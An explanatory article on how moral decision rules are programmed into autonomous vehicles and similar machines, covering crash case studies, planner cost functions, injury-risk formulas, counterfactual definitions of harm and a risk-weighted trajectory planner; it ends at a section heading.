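# Programming moral decisions into autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and drones

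## What a programmed moral decision rule is

A programmed moral decision rule is a software procedure that takes a description of a situation in which people may get hurt and returns one of the actions available to the machine. Driverless cars, armed drones and surgical robots need such procedures to the extent that they act without a person's command at each step. The field that studies how to build them is called machine ethics. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described its aim in *Why Machine Ethics?* as putting ethical decision-making into the machines themselves, which sets it apart from the older study of what people do with computers.

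Most programmed moral decision rules are not labeled as moral. They are among the settings of a program that mainly keeps a car in its lane or an instrument on its path, and the easiest way to find them is to trace how the software handles one emergency.

### One emergency, step by step

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushing a bicycle walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running experimental software from Uber's self-driving division was approaching at about 44 mph, and it struck and killed her. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the software's actions to within a tenth of a second.

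Driving software of this kind repeats a loop of sensing, prediction, planning and control. In Tempe, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, then as a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. It used these labels to predict her path, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement. As a result, it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

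Planning is the step that picks the car's path and speed. With 1.2 seconds left, the software placed her directly in the car's path, which triggered its emergency rules. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as any case that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or building up braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. The car would then brake if braking within the limits could prevent the collision; otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. The engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Control, the step that turns a plan into brake and steering commands, therefore had almost nothing to carry out, and the car was still doing 39 mph just before it hit her.

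Uber told investigators that it adopted the one-second delay because of false alarms. These are a real concern, since a car that brakes violently for a plastic bag endangers its occupants and whoever is driving behind. But a delay that protects those people increases the danger to anyone who really is in the road, so what looked like a decision about sensor noise was a decision about who bears danger.

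Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. By a rough calculation, braking at the full 7 metres per second squared from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, or to about 35 mph if the car had also obeyed the limit on how fast braking may build up. The limit on abruptness therefore mattered more than the limit on force. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash, though Volvo assumed perfect sensors. Uber later changed its software to brake as hard as the limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

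The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause and the company's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. The programmed rule may have received so little scrutiny because the operator was meant to be the safeguard.

The choice can also come well before the emergency, when the planner sets the car's speed. In January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, whereas the company's model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts both drivers at the same speed, so it doesn't test whether the car was already going too fast. According to *ODI Resume*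 (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but that a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, so on Waymo's figures a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

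### Costs, weights and limits

A planner usually compares many trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at each moment. It does so with a cost function, a formula that gives each option a total cost, and the car takes the cheapest. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a car that has only to follow a line:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

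Here *e* is the distance between the car and the line at each of *N* moments, and *δ* is the steering angle. The first sum grows as the car strays from the line, and the second grows as it steers more. The weights *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how much each term counts. Raising *C*₂ makes the car steer more gently but wander a little.

Working planners score a vehicle's options by adding several costs together. The planner that supplies the training examples in *QuAD* (2024) has costs for collisions, following too closely, harsh acceleration, leaving the centre of the lane, crossing its boundaries, speeding and making slow progress, all with weights that engineers tuned by hand. The planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) has only four terms, including one for the risk from other traffic, and its designers also chose the weights by hand. When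 a planner adds a collision cost to a progress cost, the weights determine how much one person's safety counts against another person's time.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) gives the example of overtaking a cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Suppose a car can squeeze past within its lane, cross the centre line to leave more room, or wait. The numbers below are invented.

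| Option | Danger to cyclist | Crossing the line | Delay | Total, equal weights | Total, line counts double | Total, line and delay count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Cross the line | 1 | 3 | 0 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 10 |

When the weights are equal, the car crosses the line. If an engineer wants the car to follow road markings more strictly and doubles the weight on crossing the line, the car waits. If a colleague then decides the car is too cautious and doubles the weight on delay, the car passes close to the cyclist, even though neither of them changed the weight on the danger to the cyclist.

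A vehicle's decisions also depend on whose risk the formula counts. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios with a planner that could minimise the risk to its own car, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. At one junction, the car turned left ahead of another vehicle when it counted only its own risk, but waited under the other two settings. Across the scenarios, switching from the car's own risk to the average raised the car's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Counting only other people's risk gave the worst total of the three. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, so the exact percentages may not hold in real traffic, but the direction of the shift is as expected.

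These results bear on a recent argument about safety in normal driving. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) argues that a car can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, and that these claims conflict only in abnormal conditions such as an unavoidable crash. That is true of nearly every trip if a claim to safety means a claim not to be hit. But if it means a claim to a low risk of being hit, claims conflict even in ordinary overtaking and turning, where making one person safer can make another less safe.

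An engineer may want to rule out some outcomes entirely rather than weigh them against others. A hard constraint is a condition that an action must meet, whatever the effect on other goals. Gerdes and Thornton point out that an engineer could try to weight hitting a pedestrian a million times more heavily than turning the wheel sharply, but such lopsided weights can make the calculation unstable and the car's movements extreme. It is cleaner to exclude every path that leads to a collision and let the cost function choose among the rest.

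Strict prohibitions can rule out every available option. For example, a car forbidden both to hit anything and to cross a double yellow line may have to do one or the other. The usual remedy is a "soft" constraint, which is binding as long as some option satisfies it and otherwise becomes a very large penalty. The engineer has to decide how large each penalty is, and therefore has to rank the prohibitions.

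### Where the rule comes from

People can write a rule in advance, or a machine can derive one from examples. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call these approaches top-down and bottom-up, and they also describe hybrids of the two, according to the review of their book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A top-down designer translates a moral theory or a list of prohibitions into code. A bottom-up designer uses learning or simulated evolution to produce acceptable behaviour without stating what makes it acceptable. Top-down rules can be inspected but cover only what their writers foresaw. Bottom-up rules may capture distinctions that nobody managed to write down, but they may also reproduce flaws in the examples.

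In practice the border is blurry. Wallach (2007) counts even an engineer's fine-tuning of a system toward a goal as bottom-up, which would make the ordinary hand-tuned cost function a hybrid, because people choose the terms in advance and then adjust the weights until the car drives well. *QuAD* mixes the two approaches further by using a hand-tuned planner, which has perfect knowledge of where everyone on the road is going, to produce demonstrations that other planners learn to imitate. These planners learn from choices that the original weights produced, even though the weights don't appear in their code.

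### Consequences, duties and the trolley

Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Its best-known form, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally. A planner does something very close to this when it multiplies the probability of each injury by a number for its severity and minimises the sum.

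Other philosophers hold that people have duties, and that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better result. These views are called deontological, and their standard source is Immanuel Kant. Gerdes and Thornton match duties to constraints, as they match consequences to costs. The match is useful but loose, because a constraint removes paths from a list, while many of the duties Kant had in mind concern a person's reasons for acting, which the list doesn't include.

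Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. For example, they think it is worse to drown someone than to fail to rescue them, even though the victim dies either way. A cost function that scores only outcomes gives both cases the same score. To distinguish them, its designers would have to add a term for how the harm came about, such as a penalty for steering toward a person who was in no danger before.

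Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 to examine this distinction. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto a track where one person is working. Most people would steer, but most also think that a judge may not have an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five others. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure outweighs the duty to help. The judge would injure one person to help five, whereas the driver will injure someone either way and so should injure fewer people.

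Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged Foot's answer in papers of 1976 and 1985. She replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. A bystander who does nothing allows five people to die, while one who throws the switch kills someone, so Foot's reasoning should forbid throwing it. Most people think throwing it is permissible. They also think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, or for a surgeon to cut up one healthy patient to save five with the organs, though the numbers are the same in every case. A rule based only on the numbers will treat all these cases alike. A driverless car is in some ways closer to Foot's driver than to Thomson's bystander, since the car itself threatens people.

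### Four kinds of ethical agent

How much of this a machine needs depends on what kind of agent it is meant to be. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts agents by their relation to ethics. An ethical impact agent, such as a watch that gets its owner to an appointment on time, merely has effects that matter morally. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that hands out the right amount, has safety built into its design. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between those principles. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, does this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

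A car that keeps itself in its lane is an implicit agent, since its designers did the moral thinking and built the result into the car. A human surgeon is a full agent. The ethical governor, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's software for checking a proposed use of force against coded prohibitions, is harder to classify. Unlike a cash machine, it represents its rules explicitly, but checking an action against a list falls short of working out what to do when principles conflict. Moor allows for such cases in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), where he accepts that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree.

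### Three machines, three moral settings

An autonomous car drives among strangers, most of whom never agreed to its presence, and it may not deliberately harm any of them. A military drone may be used to kill some people deliberately, but the law of war requires its operators to distinguish enemies from civilians and avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. A surgical robot operates on one patient, who has consented to the surgery because it is supposed to help, so its decisions rarely involve adding up harm across people, which is central to trolley cases.

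The machines also differ in what happens when they stop or hold back. A drone can nearly always hold its fire, although soldiers on its own side may come to harm as a result. A car can usually brake, but Uber's engineers had reasons to fear needless braking. A surgical robot that stops halfway through closing an artery has not reached a safe state. The rule "when in doubt, stop" is therefore far better for some machines than for others.

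Two questions apply to every programmed moral decision rule. The first is whether the rule picks the right action. In Tempe, the software did what its designers had specified for an emergency, but the specification was bad. The second is whether picking an action by rule, even a good rule, amounts to a moral judgement. Evans and colleagues maintain that the machine only calculates, and that the morality lies with the people who read meaning into the result.

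## Putting a number on harm

The overtaking example used made-up danger scores for the cyclist. A working planner has to calculate such scores many times a second for possible collisions. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), a paper from the Technical University of Munich published with its code, describes one way to do this. For each path the car might take, the planner gives every nearby road user a harm score between 0 and 1.

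### From speed to injury

A crash injures people largely by changing their speed very abruptly, so the calculation begins with the size of that change. For road user A in a collision with road user B, it is

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed, *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel, and *v*_rel is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. The formula follows from assuming that the two bodies move together after the impact and keep their combined momentum. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) models a collision between two cars the same way.

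Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian and the two move off together. The car's momentum is now spread over 1,575 kg, so they move at about 9.5 m/s. The pedestrian's velocity has changed by 9.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. The difference is smaller when the same car hits a 2,500 kg SUV head-on, both at 10 m/s. The car's velocity then changes by 12.5 m/s and the SUV's by 7.5 m/s.

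A second formula turns the change of speed into a harm score:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 0 and levels off near 1. The coefficient *c*₁ determines how steeply harm rises with the change of speed, *c*₀ shifts the curve left or right, and *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The Munich team estimated the coefficients from a database of US crashes, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The score represents the chance of an injury of grade 3 or worse (MAIS3+) on the six-grade Abbreviated Injury Scale. Grade 3 is a serious injury, such as a broken thigh bone.

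*HABIT* (2025), a benchmark for testing driving software against simulated pedestrians, uses a simpler curve of the same shape, 1/(1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288*v*)), where *v* is the impact speed in metres per second. It gives these values:

| Impact speed (m/s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious injury | 4% | 15% | 43% | 93% | 99.6% |

The first value is wrong, since a stationary car does not seriously injure one person in 25. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it overstates the danger of contact at very low speeds.

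### From prediction to risk

A harm score estimates how bad a collision would be, but the planner also needs the probability that one will occur. In the Munich planner, a neural network predicts where each road user will be at each future moment, as a bell-shaped probability distribution around the most likely position. The software then calculates the probability of a collision from how much of that distribution the car would cover.

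Risk is the probability multiplied by the harm score. If a car has a 2 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian and the harm score is 0.43, the risk is 0.0086. If a thousand cars did the same thing, about 20 would hit someone and between eight and nine people would be seriously injured. Multiplying conveniently puts likely bumps and unlikely disasters on one scale, but it also means the two can get the same score and be treated as equivalent.

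The probabilities at successive moments are not independent, because they concern the same two parties. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore take the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole path. As a result, a car that stays close to a cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than one that comes equally close for an instant.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the Munich harm formula in a planner that learns by trial and error, but they calculate the probability of a collision differently. Their software first checks whether the car's outline would overlap the other person's at the expected position. If not, the probability is zero. If so, the software measures the distance between the car and the person in units of the prediction's uncertainty and converts that into a probability.

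The estimated probability of a collision depends heavily on the method. Suppose the software expects a pedestrian to be one metre directly to the side of a car's centre, which is just close enough to be hit. Li and Okhrin's method gives a probability of 14 percent if the prediction has a standard deviation of half a metre, and 61 percent if the standard deviation is one metre. Adding up the probability that falls inside the outline of an ordinary car gives about 42 percent in both cases. The first check is more worrying, because it assigns no risk to a pedestrian whom the software expects to pass just clear of the bumper, however uncertain the prediction is.

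### What the score leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender, quality of life and property damage out of their model. They also chose not to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. They wanted to rely on physical relationships that hold whatever one's ethical views, and they note that leaving out personal traits is consistent with the law in many countries. But a planner will act on the score, so every omission has moral consequences.

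Refusing to rank death against disability makes them count equally. The score is the chance of an injury of grade 3 or worse, so a broken thigh bone counts the same as a fatal head injury, and a broken wrist does not count. On the *HABIT* curve, slowing from 30 to 20 m/s before an unavoidable impact lowers the score only from 99.6 to 93 percent, although the pedestrian is much less likely to die at the lower speed. A planner that relied on such a score would give little weight to braking hard in that range.

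Age can enter a harm score for two different reasons. One is the view that a young person's life is worth more because more of it is left, and most people who object to using age have this in mind. The other is that older people are frailer, so the same blow is more likely to seriously injure someone of 80 than someone of 20. Leaving age out of the score avoids judging whose life is worth more, but it understates the danger to older people. Including frailty would give them more protection, but would sometimes shift the danger to younger people. The same problem arises with sex wherever men and women differ in how easily they are injured.

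Leaving out property is easier to defend, since few people would accept a broken leg to avoid a dented door. But a score that counts only human injury also gives a dog a value of zero. And because the planner assigns one risk to each road user, a full minibus counts the same as a van with only a driver, partly because a car's sensors often cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle.

Even combining the risks to two people involves a choice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the probability that a crash will injure at least one person. Another method is to use the expected number of injuries. If two people each have an independent 30 percent chance of injury, the first method gives 0.51 and the second gives 0.6. If both are certain to be injured, the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. An engineer who chooses the first method therefore treats a second injury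 as adding little or no harm.

### How errors get into the score

Risk is probability multiplied by harm, so an error in either factor carries into the result, and a probability near zero makes the risk near zero however severe the harm. Uber's software in Tempe mispredicted the woman's path, so even a perfect injury model would have produced a risk near zero. Software can also overestimate the probability and brake needlessly, so *HABIT* also measures how often it brakes when no pedestrian is crossing.

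Tests can hide such errors. Li and Okhrin assume that the car's sensors are reliable, and instead of predicting where pedestrians will go, they take the paths the pedestrians actually followed and add random noise. Their tests therefore rarely include a pedestrian who moves very differently from the forecast.

The crash records are also flawed. NHTSA based its injury curves for vehicle occupants on a different database than the one the Munich team used. It reports that its data contain a disproportionate number of severe crashes, often omit the change of speed, and lack injury records for people in vehicles more than ten years old. The curves may therefore be wrong for people in older cars.

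Geisslinger and colleagues corrected one bias in their data. Crashes on the driver's side look worse in the records than crashes on the passenger's side, simply because the driver's seat is never empty. Without a correction, the planner would have treated the passenger's side as safer to hit. The researchers warn that any remaining bias in the model will automatically influence the car's ethical decisions.

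Leaving out a variable can distort an estimate of harm as much as bad data can. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) uses 202 recent crashes to estimate injury risk from both impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. The Munich model includes mass but not height, and mass hardly matters when the victim is on foot. Replacing the 1,500 kg car with a 2,500 kg pickup truck raises the pedestrian's change of speed only from 9.5 to 9.7 m/s. The model therefore treats the two vehicles as almost equally dangerous to a pedestrian, which is doubtful.

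If every harm score were too high by the same proportion, the planner would still rank paths correctly by risk, though it would weigh risk too heavily against delay. Uneven errors are worse because they can change the ranking. Suppose one path carries a 1 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian with a harm score of 0.43, and another carries a 3 percent chance of hitting a car whose driver has a score of 0.15. The risks are 0.0043 and 0.0045, so the planner chooses the first path. If the pedestrian's true score is 0.48, perhaps because she is old, the first path's risk is 0.0048 and the planner has made the wrong choice.

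### Harmed compared with what?

All these scores measure how badly off a person ends up. They do not measure how the person would have fared otherwise, so a surgeon's incision counts as an injury even when the operation saves the patient's life. Many philosophers hold instead that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. In simplified form, the harm done by action *a* when the outcome is *y* is

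$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

Here *ā* is a default action chosen for comparison, *y\** is an outcome that might have followed from it, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula averages over what might have happened under the default and counts only the cases in which the person would have done better.

Their main example involves a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated.

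| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |

Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain from an action, compared with the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments have an expected gain of 30 points, so a rule that maximises survival is indifferent between them, but according to the paper, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty for harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, choosing a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

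A simpler rule that penalises any death following Treatment 2 gives the same result, but only while the drugs' effects stay the same. If a new version of Treatment 2 no longer causes allergies while Treatment 1 starts to, the penalty favours the wrong drug. The paper's most ambitious theorem generalises this point. For any formula that scores only the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the formula favour a needlessly harmful action, meaning one for which an alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less harm. Retraining the software with the same formula does not help. The proof requires at least two alternatives to the default, and no action may be so attractive in itself that its worst outcome beats another action's best.

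Ordinary planner cost functions are formulas of this kind, so the theorem is relevant to them. But it shows only that a troublesome change exists, and gives no reason to think such changes are common on roads. It also assumes the counterfactual definition of harm.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the definition to software that learns from rewards. It defines a "harm rate" as the share of people for whom the action with the better average outcome is worse than the alternative would have been. The rate can be high if the action's effects vary a lot from person to person.

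One objection is that nobody can observe what the definition requires. As *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out, a patient who takes a drug never also goes without it. The 10 percent in the table depends on the assumption that allergy to Treatment 2 is unrelated to the ability to recover unaided. If all the allergic patients would have died anyway, the treatment harms nobody, and if all of them would have recovered, it harms 20 percent. A trial would show the same survival rates in every case. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, go further and argue that counterfactual analysis and analysis based only on experiments will always agree about harm, so people can do without counterfactuals in uncontroversial settings. The two treatments are a hard case for this view, because survival rates alone cannot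 distinguish them. The objection is weaker for cars, since a planner already simulates the paths it rejects, although its predictions of how other people would have reacted are uncertain.

Another objection is that the comparisons can form a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a counter-argument also titled *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three invented options for tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects). Without treatment, a sixth of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get 4. Strong antibiotics give half of them 2 and half 5. Weak antibiotics give five-sixths of them 3 and the rest 6. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.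 A doctor who switched to the less harmful option each time would end up with a treatment that is worse than doing nothing. The average outcome is 3.5 for all three options, so expected utility rates them equally and produces no circle.

This is an objection to comparing options in pairs, but not to Richens and colleagues' method. The circle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and the count ignores how much worse off each patient is. If the default stays fixed, every option gets a single number and the options can be ranked without a circle, though the ranking depends on which default is chosen.

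Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, doubt that any default action is an adequate baseline for judging harm. They describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had not bombed them, but it has surely harmed them. Their own definition instead uses a default level of welfare, roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have caused a better one. When they test for causation, they may hold some facts fixed, such as the rebels not attacking. Richens and colleagues can also count the bombing as harm by ignoring its effect on the rebels, but someone has to decide when to ignore such effects.

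The two definitions also disagree about the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 percent. The 16 percent are people who die under Treatment 1 but would have lived under Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call Treatment 1 less effective for these people, not harmful to them, which seems right. They add that Beckers and colleagues' definition takes too much computation for all but small models, a serious drawback for a planner that must compare many paths in a fraction of a second.

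In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects that it will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its designers allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the only alternative was to carry on, the manufacturer can say that the car spared him something worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which alternatives to count, but it does not settle the dispute.

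The same disagreement affects how to judge the Santa Monica collision. Waymo's default is an attentive human driver starting at the same speed, and by that comparison its car spared the girl a harder impact. If the default is a car that had already slowed to 15 mph and so could have stopped in time, Waymo's car harmed her.

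## Choosing a vehicle's path by weighing risks

After calculating the risk each path poses to each person, a planner still has to choose a path, even when the safest one for a cyclist is more dangerous for someone else. The Munich planner, the source of the harm formula above, makes this choice using a weighted sum of four ethical principles. Geisslinger and colleagues published the formula for each principle, so anyone can work out the sum by hand for a given case.

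### Four steps, ten times a second

The planner first generates candidate trajectories. It treats the route as a reference line and varies how far to the side of that line the car should be in two seconds and how fast it should be going at that point. Each combination gives one smooth path. For each path, the software calculates a risk for each nearby road user.

A two-second horizon is short, since a car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 100 km/h takes about four seconds to stop. Geisslinger (2024) developed the planner further in the dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* and found that longer horizons took more computing time without clearly improving the driving. A one-second horizon was too short to assess the risk of overtaking.

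In the second step, the planner sorts the paths into four validity levels. From lowest to highest, these contain paths the car physically cannot follow, paths on which the software predicts a collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk (*R*_max), and valid paths. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any paths, so *R*_max is a soft constraint that can be exceeded when there are no valid paths.

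The third step gives each remaining path a cost:

$$J_{\text{total}} = \begin{cases} J_{\text{risk}} + J_{\text{mobility}} + J_{\text{comfort}} & \text{if valid paths exist} \\ J_{\text{risk}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The planner weighs danger against travel time and comfort when valid paths exist, and ranks paths by risk alone when none do. In the fourth step, the car starts along the path ranked best, and a tenth of a second later the planner begins again with fresh data.

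The risk limit can change everyday driving as well as emergencies. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtook because the penalty for driving so far below its target speed outweighed the added risk. With *R*_max set at one in ten million, the software classed overtaking as invalid and the car stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about scooters or safe gaps. That value was only an illustration. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the real limit to public debate and suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication.

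### Four principles in one formula

For *n* people with risks *R*ᵢ and harm scores *H*ᵢ, the risk cost has four ingredients:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

*J_B* is the average risk, so minimising it alone gives the least-harm rule. *J_E* is the average difference in risk between two people, and it grows as risk is distributed more unequally. *J_M* is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, and minimising it gives a maximin rule. Harm scores are usually much larger than risks, so the exponent *γ*, which is at least 1, shrinks this term. *J_R* reduces the weight given to people who helped to create the danger. The number *r*ᵢ is 0 for someone with no responsibility and is always below 1.

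Geisslinger combines the principles because each can favour a very bad path when used alone. Suppose one path is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm, while a second path gives one of them a 10 percent chance of a slight injury and leaves the other safe. The equality principle alone favours the first path, since both people face the same risk. Maximin alone would favour a path with near-certain injuries over one with a remote chance of a slightly worse injury.

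The dissertation puts the terms together as

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

The 2022 preprint prints the last term as *w_B J_B*, which would cancel the first, but its text makes clear that the responsibility term belongs there. Replacing *J_B* with *J_R* in the last term would not be enough, because *J_B* is an average and *J_R* is a sum. Among three people, the risk to anyone with a responsibility above one third would count negatively, so the planner would rate a path as better for endangering them. Dividing *J_R* by *n* prevents this. Geisslinger says explicitly that the discount for responsibility is not meant to punish anyone.

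The equality term can cause a similar problem, which the division does not fix. Suppose a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.10 whatever the car does, and a cyclist faces either 0 or 0.05. Raising the cyclist's risk to 0.05 increases *J_B* from 0.05 to 0.075 but reduces *J_E* from 0.10 to 0.05. If the two terms have equal weights, the planner chooses the path that endangers the cyclist and helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. The planner will raise the lowest person's risk in this way whenever *w_E* is more than half of *w_B*, however many people are involved.

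### Three paths, three people

In a hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps in front of a car carrying one passenger. The car can brake in its lane, move left toward a cyclist, or steer into a parked car.

| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | *J_B* | *J_E* | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.18 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.60 |
| Move left | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.003 | **0.034** | **0.045** | 0.70 |
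| Hit parked car | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.040 | 0.080 | **0.15** |

If the greatest harm on each path falls on the person most at risk, braking carries a 30 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, and moving left carries a 10 percent chance of hitting the cyclist. Steering into the parked car carries an 80 percent chance of hurting the passenger, though probably not badly.

The least-harm rule steers the vehicle left, toward a cyclist who was in no danger before, while the maximin rule steers it into the parked car. The maximin result depends on taking "worst" to mean the greatest harm, as the Munich formula does. If "worst" meant the greatest risk, maximin would also steer the vehicle left, because the cyclist's risk of 0.07 is lower than the passenger's 0.12.

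Suppose *J_B* and *J_E* each have a weight of 1, *γ* is 1, and *w* is the weight on *J_M*. The total is 0.079 + 0.7*w* for moving left and 0.12 + 0.15*w* for hitting the parked car, and the car picks the lower one. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.075. Below that the car moves left, and above it the car hits the parked one, so a weight less than a tenth as large as the others is enough to change who gets hurt.

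In this example, the exponent *γ* can also decide between the passenger and the cyclist. With all three weights at 1, the planner chooses by a wide margin to hit the parked car when *γ* is 1, but moves left when *γ* is 9, because 0.7 to the ninth power is only 0.04. Geisslinger chose *γ* empirically, to bring the maximin term into the same range as the others.

Responsibility can also change which path the planner chooses. If the pedestrian crossed against a red light and the software sets *r* at 0.6, a planner that minimises only the discounted average brakes in its lane, as it does whenever *r* is above about 0.55. That path has the highest total risk of the three, and nearly all of it falls on the pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what *r* should be for any particular violation, and they accept that the software will sometimes misjudge responsibility. It cannot distinguish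 a careless pedestrian from one running for his life, and a driver who swerves to avoid something outside the car's sensor range may look responsible for the danger.

The example simplifies the planner in two ways. First, the real software lists the car's own risk separately for each possible collision, because adding these risks up would systematically make the car look worse off than everyone else. Second, the example leaves out the effect of the sorting step. If the software expected a collision only on the parked-car path, it would put that path on a lower level and not weigh it against the others. The car would then hit the parked one only if the other two paths also led to expected collisions, whatever the weight on maximin.

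### What the simulations found

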